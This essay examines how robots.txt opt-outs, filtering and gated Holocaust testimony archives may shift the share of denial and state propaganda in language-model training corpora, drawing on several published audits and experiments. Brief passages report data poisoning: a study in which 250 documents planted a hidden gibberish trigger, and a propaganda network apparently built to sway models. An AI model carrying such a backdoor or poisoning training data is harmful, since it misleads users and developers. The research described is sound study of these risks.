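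Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also did not examine any training corpus or test any model. In Fast Company Middle East, Steinacker-Olsztyn goes further than the study, saying that the blocks are changing the proportion of legitimate data available to models. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute responds in the same article that developers filter and weight their data, and could presumably identify untrustworthy sites just as the researchers did.

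Simon's point is strong for a site like the Institute for Historical Review, since a developer could easily find its rating. It is weaker for a small blog or a local-language site that nobody has rated. Robots.txt files can't show whether developers actually remove even the well-known sites from their corpora.

### Museums and memorials are not newspapers

The study has no separate category for museums and archives, which hold much of the reputable text on the Holocaust. The closest available figures suggest that they block AI crawlers far less than newspapers do. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services, covers 100 museum sites of all kinds. Of these, 11% disallowed CCBot, 9% GPTBot, 7% ClaudeBot and 3% OAI-SearchBot.

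The denial share barely changes if the reputable pages come from museums instead of newspapers. It rises from 2% to about 2.2% if 11% of the 980 reputable pages and 3.1% of the denial pages drop out of Common Crawl. Opt-outs in robots.txt would therefore hardly matter for a massacre that museums have documented thoroughly on open pages.

Blocks on museums' servers could still make a larger difference. In *TMP vs the Robot Army* (2025), The Museum Platform, a web host for museums, describes using firewall rules as well as robots.txt against AI crawlers, because heavy crawling slows every site on a shared server. One host can therefore block AI crawlers from many small museums' sites at once, even though those museums may not object to AI companies using their pages.

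There also seems to be no published account of the AI crawler rules of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Yad Vashem or the Auschwitz memorial. Because robots.txt files are public, a researcher could read those of these institutions and several dozen denial sites in a day, and could then repeat the ClaudeBot test on their servers.

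## An experiment that trained models without the sites that opted out

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, April 2025) measured how much text a model loses to opt-outs and tested whether the loss changes what it knows. Counts of robots.txt files don't show either. The team, from EPFL and ETH Zürich, prepared the same training corpus twice, once with all its pages and once without the pages of sites that had opted out, and trained a model on each version. None of the test sets was about atrocities or denial, so the experiment is relevant to denial only as evidence about the effects of losing text in general.

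### What the opt-outs removed

The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a version of Common Crawl's archive filtered for educational pages. They dropped every page whose site, as of January 2025, disallowed the crawlers on their list. The list had 11 AI crawlers and settings, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Google-Extended, plus the general rule against all crawlers. This removed 8% of the tokens, the words and parts of words that developers use to measure text.

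The filter applied opt-outs retroactively. If a newspaper first blocked GPTBot in 2024, it also removed the newspaper's articles from 2012, although Common Crawl still holds them. A developer therefore loses the 8% only if it applies current opt-outs to old copies. Downloading FineWeb-Edu without this filter keeps all of that text.

The age of the copies also affects the comparison between the two models. If a site was already blocking CCBot when the crawler visited, neither version of the corpus contains pages from that visit. The experiment therefore mostly measures the effect of losing older pages, and it can't show what a model misses when a site has been closed to crawlers from the start.

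Fan and colleagues identify ten news sites, including the BBC and The New York Times, and nine medical sites, such as WebMD and Healthline, among the 50 sites with the largest losses. The news sites held about 1 billion tokens and the medical sites about 10 billion. The news total is small, probably because the educational filter had discarded much ordinary reporting before the experiment began. This makes FineWeb-Edu a poor guide to how opt-outs affect what models learn about an atrocity that people know mainly through the press.

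The researchers used an automatic classifier to sort the pages by subject and format. The two versions of the corpus had nearly the same mix. News articles and pages on science and technology made up somewhat less of the filtered version, and personal blogs made up somewhat more.

The blogs' share grew only because other pages were removed. Few personal blogs deny a genocide, but a blog has no editor to stop its owner from doing so. This small shift is consistent with the concern that opt-outs give denial sites a larger share.

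### Copies of blocked articles stayed in the corpus

A block on one site doesn't remove copies of its text from other sites. To look for copies, the researchers searched both versions for runs of 50 consecutive words or tokens that also appear on three of the sites that had opted out:

| Site that opted out | Matching documents, all pages | Matching documents, opt-outs removed |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
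| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Removing the opted-out sites reduced the share of documents that match The New York Times by only a quarter. The researchers read the remaining matches and found that many were republished articles. One small site had posted a Times report about Google's quantum computing laboratory. Another site had quoted a passage from an opinion piece, so a match can be much less than a full copy.

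The other two rows are weak evidence of copying from the sites themselves. Medical Xpress often reposts university press releases and agency reports that other sites also post. The Stack Exchange matches were mostly passages that its users quoted from elsewhere, including some lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

Republished copies make up for the loss of some reporting on atrocities. If a news agency covers a war crimes verdict, dozens of sites may carry the report, and one newspaper's block removes only one copy. But a local paper's interview with a survivor may not appear anywhere else. A denial site that quotes a newspaper at length to dispute it would also count as a match, even though the newspaper's account would then reach the model surrounded by denial.

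### How to measure a data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on all the pages and one trained without the opted-out pages. Everything else about the two models has to be the same. In symbols,

gap = score with all pages − score with opt-outs removed

so a positive gap is the price of respecting the opt-outs. Each test has its own gap, which may also change with the size of the model and the amount of training.

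The researchers measured the effect in two ways. The direct way was to train two models from scratch, one with the sites that opted out and one without them. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, so the second trained on other pages in place of the missing ones. This design suits the question about denial, which also concerns the mix of text more than the amount.

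Training from scratch is expensive, so the other method starts from a single model already trained on 90 billion tokens without opted-out pages. The researchers trained copies of this model on another 10 billion tokens each, gradually reducing the size of the parameter updates. One copy continued on the filtered corpus, and others trained on that corpus with the opted-out news, medical or science pages restored in their natural proportion. The researchers then repeated the procedure with 1.6 trillion tokens followed by 100 billion.

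This method is only approximate, since a page used at the end of training may affect the model differently from one used at the start. But it can separate the effect of medical sites from that of newspapers.

### General knowledge hardly changed

The researchers evaluated the models trained from scratch on ten standard tests of general knowledge, reasoning and language. To simulate all newspapers opting out, they also trained a third model after removing the pages of 1,158 news publishers from the filtered corpus, which cut about another 4% of its tokens.

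| Training corpus | Average of ten tests | MMLU | Winogrande | Average without Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5 | 32.0 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Opt-outs removed | 42.8 | 32.0 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| Opt-outs and news publishers removed | 42.6 | 31.8 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

(The last column is a recalculation from the published scores. The ten scores for the third model actually average 42.75, so the published 42.6 may be a slip.)

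The filtered model did 0.3 points better overall than the one trained on all the pages, but its whole advantage comes from Winogrande, a test of whether a model can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Without Winogrande, the filtered model is 0.3 points worse. It did five points better on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%. There is no obvious reason why removing some newspapers and medical sites would improve that score, so most of the five-point difference is probably noise.

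Fan and colleagues report one model for each corpus. They would need several per corpus, trained from different random starting points, to know how much scores vary when the data stays the same. Their result rules out a large loss of general knowledge in models of this size, but not a small loss or gain.

Another weakness is that the models had little knowledge to lose. All three scored about 32% on MMLU, a broad exam with four answers per question, where guessing gives 25%.

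The researchers also expected the third model to do worse on questions about political claims and about facts that change over time, but it did not. They believe republished articles and other sources made up for the missing newspapers. The surviving copies of Times articles make this plausible, but nobody removed the copies to see whether the scores would fall. Also, the questions about changing facts come from Wikipedia edits, so a model could learn many of the answers from encyclopaedias rather than newspapers.

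### Resistance to falsified claims

The model trained without opted-out pages did worse on claims that people had altered on purpose to mislead a language model, which looks more worrying for a question about denial. These claims are part of Pinocchio, a set of factual questions the researchers gave the models. The same model also did worse on questions about facts from tables, lists and databases.

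Fan and colleagues describe both gaps as noticeable but report no test of whether they could have arisen by chance. To explain the gaps, they guess that newspaper articles help a model resist falsified facts, and that science and medical sites hold much of the text in tables and lists. Removing only newspapers from the full corpus would test the first explanation, but the model trained without news was also trained without the medical and science sites.

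In a similar test, the researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to prepare four continuations for excerpts from New York Times articles. One was the original text, and the other three were nearly identical but each contained a factual error, such as a changed name or place. The model trained on all pages picked the original in 50.6% of 1,000 cases, compared with 48.6% for the filtered model and 48.9% for the one trained without news publishers.

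Fan and colleagues count a low score as good because they were testing whether the filtered model had memorised less copyrighted text. For denial, a high score is better, because a model that prefers the true version to a doctored one is safer. But the difference is only 20 questions in 1,000, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much. When the researchers added the opted-out news pages at the end of the filtered model's training, the model scored 48.4%, no better than before.

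Denial also differs from the falsehoods in either test, which are altered sentences that appear nowhere in the corpus. To reject one of those, the model only has to detect a conflict with the corpus. But the claim that the gas chambers are a hoax appears on many real pages, and the model may have trained on hundreds of them, so the balance between those pages and reputable ones matters. The experiment did not deliberately vary that balance, and nobody checked whether it had changed.

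### The medical gap

The clearest loss was in medicine. These are the scores of models that finished their training with and without the opted-out medical pages:

| Test | Total training | Without medical pages | With medical pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 100 billion tokens | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| PubMedQA | 1.7 trillion tokens | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Pinocchio (health and science) | 100 billion tokens | 41.5 | 42.1 |
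| Pinocchio (health and science) | 1.7 trillion tokens | 44.5 | 46.9 |

Fan and colleagues call this a consistent signal, which seems too strong for the shorter runs, where one score rose slightly and the other fell. They suggest judging the noise by putting back opted-out news or mathematics pages, which should make no difference to a medical test, so any change in those scores is probably random. In the longer runs, the models without the medical pages scored 61.2 to 61.6 on PubMedQA, and the model with them scored 63.0. On the Pinocchio questions, the models without them scored 44.5 to 45.6, and the model with them scored 46.9. The medical gap therefore looks real after 1.7 trillion tokens.

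The same check shows that a one-point difference can be unreliable. In the shorter runs, the score on questions about changing facts rose from 53.0 to 54.2 with the news pages put back and to 54.3 with the medical pages put back.

The news pages produced no clear gain on the tests chosen for them, but the experiment had only a tenth as many tokens of news as of medical text, so it doesn't prove that medical text is harder to replace. It does suggest that opt-outs matter more where a few publishers supply much of the specialised text, which would apply more to a massacre with few sources than to the Holocaust as a whole.

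### Larger models may behave differently

The experiment's models have 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models chatbots run on, and another test shows that this difference could matter a lot. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in the Times articles. The small model trained on all pages answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without the sites that opted out answered 27.5%, when guessing would give 25%. Without seeing the articles, DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% of its own questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 89.8%.

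Fan and colleagues conclude that the filtered model lost some knowledge from the Times. That would be unsurprising, but 14 questions in 1,000 is weak evidence of such a loss. After 1.7 trillion tokens, the models trained with and without the opted-out news pages also scored almost the same (30.1% and 30.2%).

Using larger models could widen or narrow the gap. Larger models memorise more readily, so they can lose more when a newspaper leaves the corpus. But they may also learn a fact from a single remaining copy when a small model would not. The researchers could not afford to train larger models, so they leave the question open.

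Some of the same researchers also worked on full-size models trained under the same rule. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older crawls and trained the models on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages. They report that, on multilingual tests, Apertus rivals or beats comparable models released without their training data.

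Apertus is good evidence that a developer can respect opt-outs and still build a capable model. But it can't be used to measure the compliance gap, because nobody trained an otherwise identical model that included the pages it left out. The developers also filtered out toxic text, which may have removed some denial pages and would make any comparison with another company's model harder to interpret.

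### Estimates of how much text has been lost

Estimates for other datasets are lower than the 8% loss from FineWeb-Edu. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), which studied the year from 2023 to 2024, when the first wave of blocks arrived, found that robots.txt rules had closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, an older filtered version of Common Crawl. Fan and colleagues estimate 5–7% for April 2024 across C4 and two other large corpora, RefinedWeb and Dolma.

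The increase from 5% to 8% isn't a reliable measure of growth, because C4 and FineWeb-Edu contain different pages. No estimate in tokens seems to cover changes since January 2025, such as Cloudflare's blocking of AI crawlers by default. The website for *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* lists more than 487,000 domains in the paper's English data that restrict AI crawlers, but the number of domains doesn't show how much text they hold.

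The loss also varies widely around the average from site to site. Longpre and colleagues found that more than 28% of the tokens from the most actively maintained and important sources in C4 were closed. Much of the best text on a well-known genocide is on such sites, so the share of it lost could be several times the average. Opt-outs rarely cover museums' pages, so less of their text may have been lost.

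Fan and colleagues filtered by robots.txt alone. Crawlers can't easily act on terms of service, which are legal documents written for people. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restrict crawling in some way. If developers ever had to honour those terms, they would lose far more data than this experiment removed.

### What the losses would do to denial's share

These figures can go into the formula for the denial share, in which only the difference between the two withdrawals matters. Assume a corpus in which 1% of the text on some atrocity comes from denial sites and the rest is reputable:

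| Assumption | Reputable text lost | Denial text lost | Denial share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss as in FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 0% | 1.09% |
| The same, with 1,158 news publishers also gone | about 12% | 0% | 1.13% |
| Loss as at C4's most important sources | 28% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Text leaves in proportion to the sites that block | 60.0% | 9.1% | 2.2% |

Denial's share more than doubles in the last row, which uses the proportions of reputable and misinformation sites that disallow at least one AI crawler. In the first row, it rises by less than a tenth. Starting from 0.1% instead of 1% would change this contrast little, with the share reaching about 0.11% in the first row and 0.23% in the last.

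These results are calculated from assumptions, not measured. No one has established the 1% figure. The first row applies a loss averaged over every subject to pages about one atrocity, and also assumes that no denial site opted out.

The last row has more serious faults. It assumes that every site holds the same amount of text, that a site refusing any one of 63 crawlers is closed to all of them, that all reputable text is news, and that the corpus has no old or republished copies. Most of these assumptions raise the result, so 2.2% is better read as a high estimate for a typical atrocity than as a forecast. The figure could still be higher for a recent massacre that only a few newspapers covered.

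The first row is probably closer to the truth for a large, well-documented genocide, at least in a corpus like FineWeb-Edu. Even in that corpus, the educational filter could have changed the share of denial content before any opt-outs did.

A researcher could replace much of this guesswork with a count, without training any models. Fan and colleagues have published their lists of domains and a label for each document in FineWeb, FineWeb2 and FineWeb-Edu that shows whether its site had opted out. The researcher could search those corpora for pages about Srebrenica, mark the ones from known denial sites, and compare those sites' share of the pages with and without the opted-out ones.

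## Propaganda and denial sites found in Common Crawl and C4

Nobody appears to have published such a count for denial sites, but journalists and researchers have searched open corpora for extremist sites and state propaganda. Their results give some idea of what gets past developers' filters and what models learn from it. An October 2026 audit tracked state-controlled news outlets through twelve years of crawls, and their share rose sharply when other publishers' pages disappeared.

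### Extremist sites in C4

In April 2023 The Washington Post published an analysis of C4, a dataset Google made by filtering a single 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. C4 supplied 15% of the training text for Meta's first LLaMA model, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*. In Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*, the reporters say that the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation that had rebuilt the dataset, gave them a list of the 15.7 million domains in C4, which they ranked by number of tokens.

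Gizmodo and The Guardian's *Fresh concerns raised over sources of training material for AI systems* (2023) reported where some of the notorious sites stood:

| Site | What it is | Place in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| RT | Russian state news outlet | Among the 100 largest |
| Breitbart | Far-right American news site | Among the 200 largest |
| VDARE | White nationalist site | Among the 1,000 largest |
| Stormfront | White supremacist forum | 27,505th |
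| 4chan | Anonymous message board | 484,297th |

None of these is a dedicated denial site, and none of the three accounts of the analysis names one. Stormfront comes closest, because neo-Nazi forums commonly carry Holocaust denial, but its rank doesn't show how much of its text concerns the Holocaust. C4 included both Stormfront and 4chan, so it probably included some denial sites too. This was easy to check, because the Post put a tool online that could look up any domain in C4.

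The amounts were small. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, made up 0.00004% of C4's tokens, while The New York Times made up 0.06%, or 1,500 times as much. But the 1,000 largest domains held only 8% of the tokens. Most of C4 came from much smaller sites, which probably include both denial sites and local museum sites.

In the same year, Joris Veerbeek of Utrecht University's Data School and Eva Hofman of the magazine De Groene Amsterdammer audited the Dutch part of mC4, a multilingual version of C4 that Google built from 71 Common Crawl collections. They also found Stormfront, along with a conspiracy site and an anti-Islamic blog, according to Techzine's *ChatGPT based on illegal sites, private data and piracy*. The third-largest source, with 1.2% of the text, was the Dutch courts' website of judgments. Court records are one possible substitute for newspapers that opt out.

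Both audits describe text from before the first AI crawler blocks, so neither can show whether anyone's share has grown since.

### Pravda, RT and Glassbridge in Common Crawl

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published a more recent audit in April 2026. For DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, researchers searched Common Crawl for pages from Russian and Chinese propaganda operations. They then tested whether one of Meta's large models, Llama 3.1 405B Base, could recite some of the text:

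| Material | Pages in Common Crawl | Could the model recite it? |
|---|---|---|
| English site of the Pravda network | 37 in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not testable, as most pages are newer than the model |
| An RT article from January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 | No |
| Glassbridge articles | Pages without any article text | No |
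| A press release on Glassbridge sites | Complete pages | Yes, almost word for word |

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab believes the network's purpose is to influence language models. The English site's robots.txt file allows crawlers, and its sitemap gives them a list of pages to follow, which makes the pages easy to collect. DFRLab thinks CCBot began to rank the domain more highly in late 2024.

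Even so, 40,000 pages would be less than 0.002% of the October 2026 collection alone, which Common Crawl says has 2.16 billion pages. DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less text. That forecast is reasonable because the pages' share of the text on those subjects must be much higher than 0.002%, but DFRLab did not measure that share.

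Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media under other names. Its sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, does not run, so the archive has the pages without the articles. Common Crawl could miss the content of a denial site or a museum's online exhibition for the same reason.

### What a recited article shows

Llama 3.1 405B Base is a base model, meaning Meta had not yet trained it to hold a conversation. It continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and compared its continuation with the original. This test would have been less reliable on ChatGPT, because the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot hides much of what it has memorised.

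A close match over several sentences is strong evidence that the model trained on the text, but it does not show which site the text came from. The RT article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and other sites may have copied it. The press release, which advertised a Chinese documentary about the Iraq War, also went out through the distribution service PR Newswire, so Llama's training data could have included the release without including any Glassbridge page.

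A model's failure to continue an article is harder to interpret, because models seldom memorise a text that appears only once or twice in training. Articles from Reliable Russian News could have been in Meta's corpus and changed the model slightly, even if it cannot reproduce them. DFRLab concludes that Doppelgänger, the Russian operation behind the site, has made little progress in compromising language models, but the test supports only the conclusion that this model had not memorised the articles DFRLab tried.

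DFRLab also doesn't report how many articles it tested or how often the model could continue an ordinary news story, so the RT result could be typical of any widely copied article from 2023.

Anyone could repeat the test with the opening lines of well-known Holocaust denial tracts. A match would confirm that a tract was in the training corpus. The model might still reject the tract's claims in conversation, because a model can memorise both a forgery and the court judgment that exposed it.

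State propaganda is only a loose analogy for denial sites. RT is a large news organisation with many links from other sites, which CCBot prioritises, and the Pravda network publishes an enormous number of articles, while the Institute for Historical Review has minimal traffic. DFRLab also chose the laboratories story partly because there was little non-Russian reporting on it, whereas a page denying Auschwitz competes with an enormous amount of reputable text. The analogy is closer for sites denying a massacre that hardly anyone outside one country has written about.

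### Evidence that such text changes answers

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in July 2026, is a stronger study of state propaganda. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a large multilingual training corpus, for five-word sequences that matched Chinese state-coordinated media. They found matches in 3.1 million, or 1.64%, of the Chinese-language documents. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24% in some cases.

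Denial could follow the same pattern. A denial site may supply a negligible share of a whole corpus but a large share of its text on the event the site was set up to deny. The corpus-wide figures for Stormfront and Kiwi Farms cannot rule this out.

Unlike DFRLab, Waight and colleagues also compared how often models recite state media with how often they recite ordinary web text. Commercial models completed distinctive state-media phrases 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed general text from CulturaX. Messing, a member of the team, later found that newer models complete such phrases substantially more often.

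The researchers then trained Llama-2-13b, an older Meta model, further on state-coordinated articles. After 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. This is the best evidence so far that a modest amount of one-sided text can change what a model says about a subject.

The experiment does not show that denial pages would have the same effect. Its additional training was concentrated at the end, with no competing accounts mixed in, and it measured favourability, which is easier to shift than a claim about whether an event took place. Later training can also correct a chatbot's answers about the Holocaust.

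DFRLab cites an October 2025 study in which researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a hidden trigger phrase. That result isn't evidence about whether such documents can change a model's answers about history.

### State-controlled outlets gained share as other publishers left

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring a growing share of denial content. They searched FineWeb, a filtered English version of Common Crawl, and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and extracted every page they could match to a state media outlet. They labeled the outlets using State Media Monitor, a database that distinguishes state media with independent editors, such as the BBC, from those under government control, such as RT.

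In the English crawls, controlled outlets' share of all state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share jumped in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled, and again in 2024, when the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the 2024 jump to publishers opting out of crawling.

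The second jump is the mechanism by which denial sites might gain share, with controlled outlets in their place. In early 2023 the controlled share was about 67%. For it to reach 93% without any new controlled pages, independent outlets would have to withdraw about 85% of theirs, far more than the 8% loss that Fan and colleagues measured across FineWeb-Edu. A few large broadcasters supply most of the independent pages, so a few decisions could cause a loss that large.

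Li and colleagues inferred the cause from page counts and did not check the broadcasters' robots.txt files, so changes in what CCBot collects could explain some of the fall. They date the sharp rise to late 2024, but in their figures for individual crawls, the controlled share was already 78–80% in May and June of that year. An earlier start to the rise would better fit the timing of the first wave of blocks.

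The size of the rise also depends on how outlets are labelled. State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, as controlled in 2025, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the rise is still steep, from 33% to 82%. The controlled group is also mixed. It includes Al Jazeera as well as RT, and a page from a controlled outlet may be an accurate football report.

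Over the same period, state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so controlled outlets' share of the whole corpus rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. It had been roughly twice as high in early 2017. A developer watching only the whole corpus would hardly have noticed the large shift within state media. The 93% also applies only to the latest crawl in the audit, and a model trained on every crawl since 2013 still learns from the older BBC pages.

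### How developers filter a crawl

Developers usually combine several kinds of filter. A blocklist removes every page from named domains. Deduplication removes repeated text. Quality filters remove pages that look like spam or junk. They use either fixed rules or a classifier, a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good.

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the Latvian company Tilde built the training corpus for a model covering 34 European languages. The corpus comes largely from existing web collections, including CulturaX and FineWeb-2. Tilde examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language, then removed unwanted sources using public blocklists and its own. This probably catches large propaganda outlets, but a small denial site would rank far below the top 300, as Stormfront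 did in C4, and the filter would miss it unless a public blocklist included it.

Tilde next removed repeated lines and discarded documents in which more than half the paragraphs were duplicates. This limits the influence of a denial tract copied by fifty sites, but also removes copies of a news agency's report on a war crimes verdict. For English, it relied on the deduplication that the original datasets' makers had already done.

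FineWeb is deduplicated one crawl at a time because models trained on a corpus deduplicated as a whole performed worse. A page that stays online and open can therefore enter the corpus again with every crawl. When Li and colleagues kept only one copy of each web address, their English collection shrank from 79 million pages to 21 million. CCBot's yearly visits to a denial page add copies of it to the corpus, but a newspaper that has blocked CCBot gains none.

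Tilde's quality rules check surface features of the text, rejecting a document if, for example, it has fewer than 50 words or if digits make up more than 11% of its characters. A denial essay in ordinary prose passes easily, but a memorial's list of victims might fail because an entry such as "Rosa Levin, born 1903, murdered 14 August 1942" is more than a fifth digits.

A classifier might be no better at filtering out denial. Techzine reports that OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 gave more weight to text that scored well, which most benefited Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Veerbeek and Hofman judged the filter rather poor for Dutch, according to Utrecht University's *Article by Data School and De Groene on the sources of ChatGPT* (2023). A classifier that rewards an educated style could also favour a denial tract with footnotes over a survivor's plain account.

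Filters based on offensive words have a different weakness, since a word alone can't separate historical writing from a neo-Nazi's posts. Google used such a filter for C4, yet Storybench reports that the corpus still has 72,000 mentions of "swastika". Some of those must come from museums and history books.

Tilde's blocklists included Russian propaganda domains banned in the European Union, but the team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text. So they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

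Such a filter removes a lot of propaganda, but it also removes legitimate history. Much of what Russian speakers have written about the mass shootings of Jews in the occupied Soviet Union would presumably fall into the groups on history and war, and be removed with them. The model then learns less about the subject, and denial pages can even make up a larger share of what remains if their vocabulary places them in a group the filter keeps.

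### Denial on official websites

Blocklists work best against sites that nobody wants to defend. Government websites are harder to handle with a blocklist because they have formal prose, many incoming links and useful pages on other subjects. A developer who blocked a foreign ministry's website to remove its account of a genocide would also lose its visa rules and treaty texts.

Turkey rejects the charge of genocide against the Armenians, but no published audit appears to have searched a training corpus for official Turkish pages on 1915. A page that admits mass deaths but disputes any intent to destroy the Armenians would also be hard to classify. Tilde's filter for sensitive subjects covered only Russian text, so it would not have removed such a page in Turkish.

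State Media Monitor lists news outlets and leaves out ministries, but Li and colleagues' figures give an idea of how prominent official voices are in the languages that matter for two contested genocides. The last column multiplies the other two:

| Language in the corpus | State media's share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of state media pages | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
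|---|---|---|---|
| English (2025) | 0.19% | 93% | 0.2% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% | 3.1% |
| Bosnian | 4.8% | 93.1% | 4.5% |
| Serbian (Cyrillic script) | 5.1% | 99.9% | 5.1% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |

Controlled outlets are at least 15 times as prominent in these languages as in English. Part of the Bosnian figure probably comes from Serbian state outlets. They supply 991,000 pages in the multilingual corpus, but the two Serbian rows together account for only about 250,000 pages of state media. Software has trouble telling Bosnian from Serbian in Latin script, so many of the other pages are likely labeled as Bosnian. If so, a model could learn about Srebrenica partly from Serbian state media labeled as Bosnian text.

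Most of these pages have nothing to do with genocide, and nobody has counted the pages that deny one. But the figures show that a blocklist of fringe sites would miss the largest sources of official history in Turkish and Serbian. Removing those sources would also discard a lot of unrelated text, since controlled outlets supply one in 15 pages of the Serbian text in Latin script.

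## Holocaust testimony archives with restricted access

Crawlers have probably never collected most recorded Holocaust testimony, so it is missing before any filtering takes place. The largest collections consist of video interviews that people can watch only after registering, and often only through a subscribing library. Unlike the newspapers that block GPTBot, these archives restricted access long before chatbots existed.

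### Who can watch the interviews

The Visual History Archive at the University of Southern California (USC) is the world's largest collection of video testimony from survivors of the Holocaust and other genocides. According to USC Shoah Foundation's *Institutions with Access to the Visual History Archive*, it has 57,466 testimonies and three levels of access:

| Viewer | Testimonies available |
|---|---|
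| Anyone who registers for free | 4,278 |
| Users at 232 institutions in 36 countries with partial subscriptions | From a handful to several thousand |
| Users at 181 institutions in 23 countries with full subscriptions | All |

Free registration gives access to about 7% of the interviews and to an index of all of them. The index covers places, periods and the names of more than 2 million people. Someone researching a town can find which survivors talk about it but usually can't listen to their interviews.

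Some interviews are also on YouTube. Viewers watched 138 million minutes of testimony there in 2024, according to USC Shoah Foundation's *Our History*, though viewing time doesn't show how many interviews are available.

USC Shoah Foundation's *Terms of Use* (2017) forbid visitors to copy, download or make derivative works from its material, except as fair use under US copyright law. The foundation last revised these terms five years before ChatGPT's release and doesn't appear to have published a separate policy on AI training. The ban on copying seems broad enough to cover a training crawler, unless training counts as fair use, which is contested.

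Yale University's Fortunoff Video Archive is much smaller and stricter about access. It holds more than 4,400 testimonies from survivors, witnesses, bystanders and liberators, according to Boston College, and they total 12,000 hours, according to Fort Hays State University. To watch any of them, a viewer must create an account on Aviary, the archive's access system, and then request permission. Boston College tells its users that the confirmation email is meant to check that they are not bots.

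To watch testimonies in Yale's Fortunoff archive, viewers need approval and access through a partner institution. Approval takes only a few minutes, and one request covers the whole collection, according to Sarah Lawrence College's *Instructions for Accessing the Yale Fortunoff Video Archive for Holocaust Testimonies*. At Brandeis University, users must go through the library's link. University of Toronto Libraries' *Fortunoff Video Archive for Holocaust Testimonies* tells users to watch in person at one of two workstations in the rare book library. Viewers at partner sites may take notes but may not copy, record or distribute anything.

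### What a text crawler misses

A text crawler can't collect what a survivor says in a video unless someone has posted a transcript on an open page. Sources disagree on whether the Visual History Archive has transcripts. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which offers the archive to its visitors, tells them that the archive has no transcripts or translations, only English keywords for each minute of an interview. Koret Foundation's *USC Shoah Foundation debuts redesigned Visual History Archive* lists transcripts among the features of the redesign that the USC Shoah Foundation launched in November 2022.

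The museum's notice may be older than the redesign, or the transcripts may cover only some interviews. Either way, CCBot doesn't log in, so it would miss any transcripts that require registration.

In 2020 the genealogy company Ancestry began offering free searches of the archive's index data from nearly 50,000 Jewish survivors' testimonies, according to infoDOCKET's *USC Shoah Foundation Institute for Visual History and Education Announces New Partnership* (2020). Users type a relative's name into a search form, which a crawler that follows links wouldn't normally do. Even if a crawler got the index data, the data would identify the people and places a survivor mentions but include very little about what happened to them.

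The amount of missing text is probably large. If speech in the interviews averages about 120 words a minute, Fortunoff's 12,000 hours would produce about 86 million words. The Visual History Archive has 13 times as many testimonies, so its transcripts would run to about a billion words if the interviews are similarly long. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the opt-outs of ten large news sites removed close to that amount from FineWeb-Edu. Losing access to the testimony could matter much more to what a model learns about atrocities, because nearly all of it concerns genocide or the lives around it, while the news sites cover every subject.

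Not all of the testimony would help an English-language model, since survivors gave the interviews in more than 30 languages. A company that transcribes YouTube videos for training could recover some testimony that a text crawl misses.

### Restrictions older than chatbots

These restrictions are not a response to AI. When Syracuse University's library joined the Visual History Archive, the university was one of only 10 partner universities in the world with the complete collection (Syracuse University, 2008). The archive now has 181 full subscribers. Anyone who registers can access 4,278 interviews, up slightly from the 4,000 listed on an earlier version of the foundation's access page.

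Fortunoff's restrictions also predate the first AI crawler blocks. Its viewers were already registering and requesting access when Clark (2019) wrote *How do I find and request Fortunoff Video Archive testimonies?* for users at Keene State College. Aviary had simplified the process that April.

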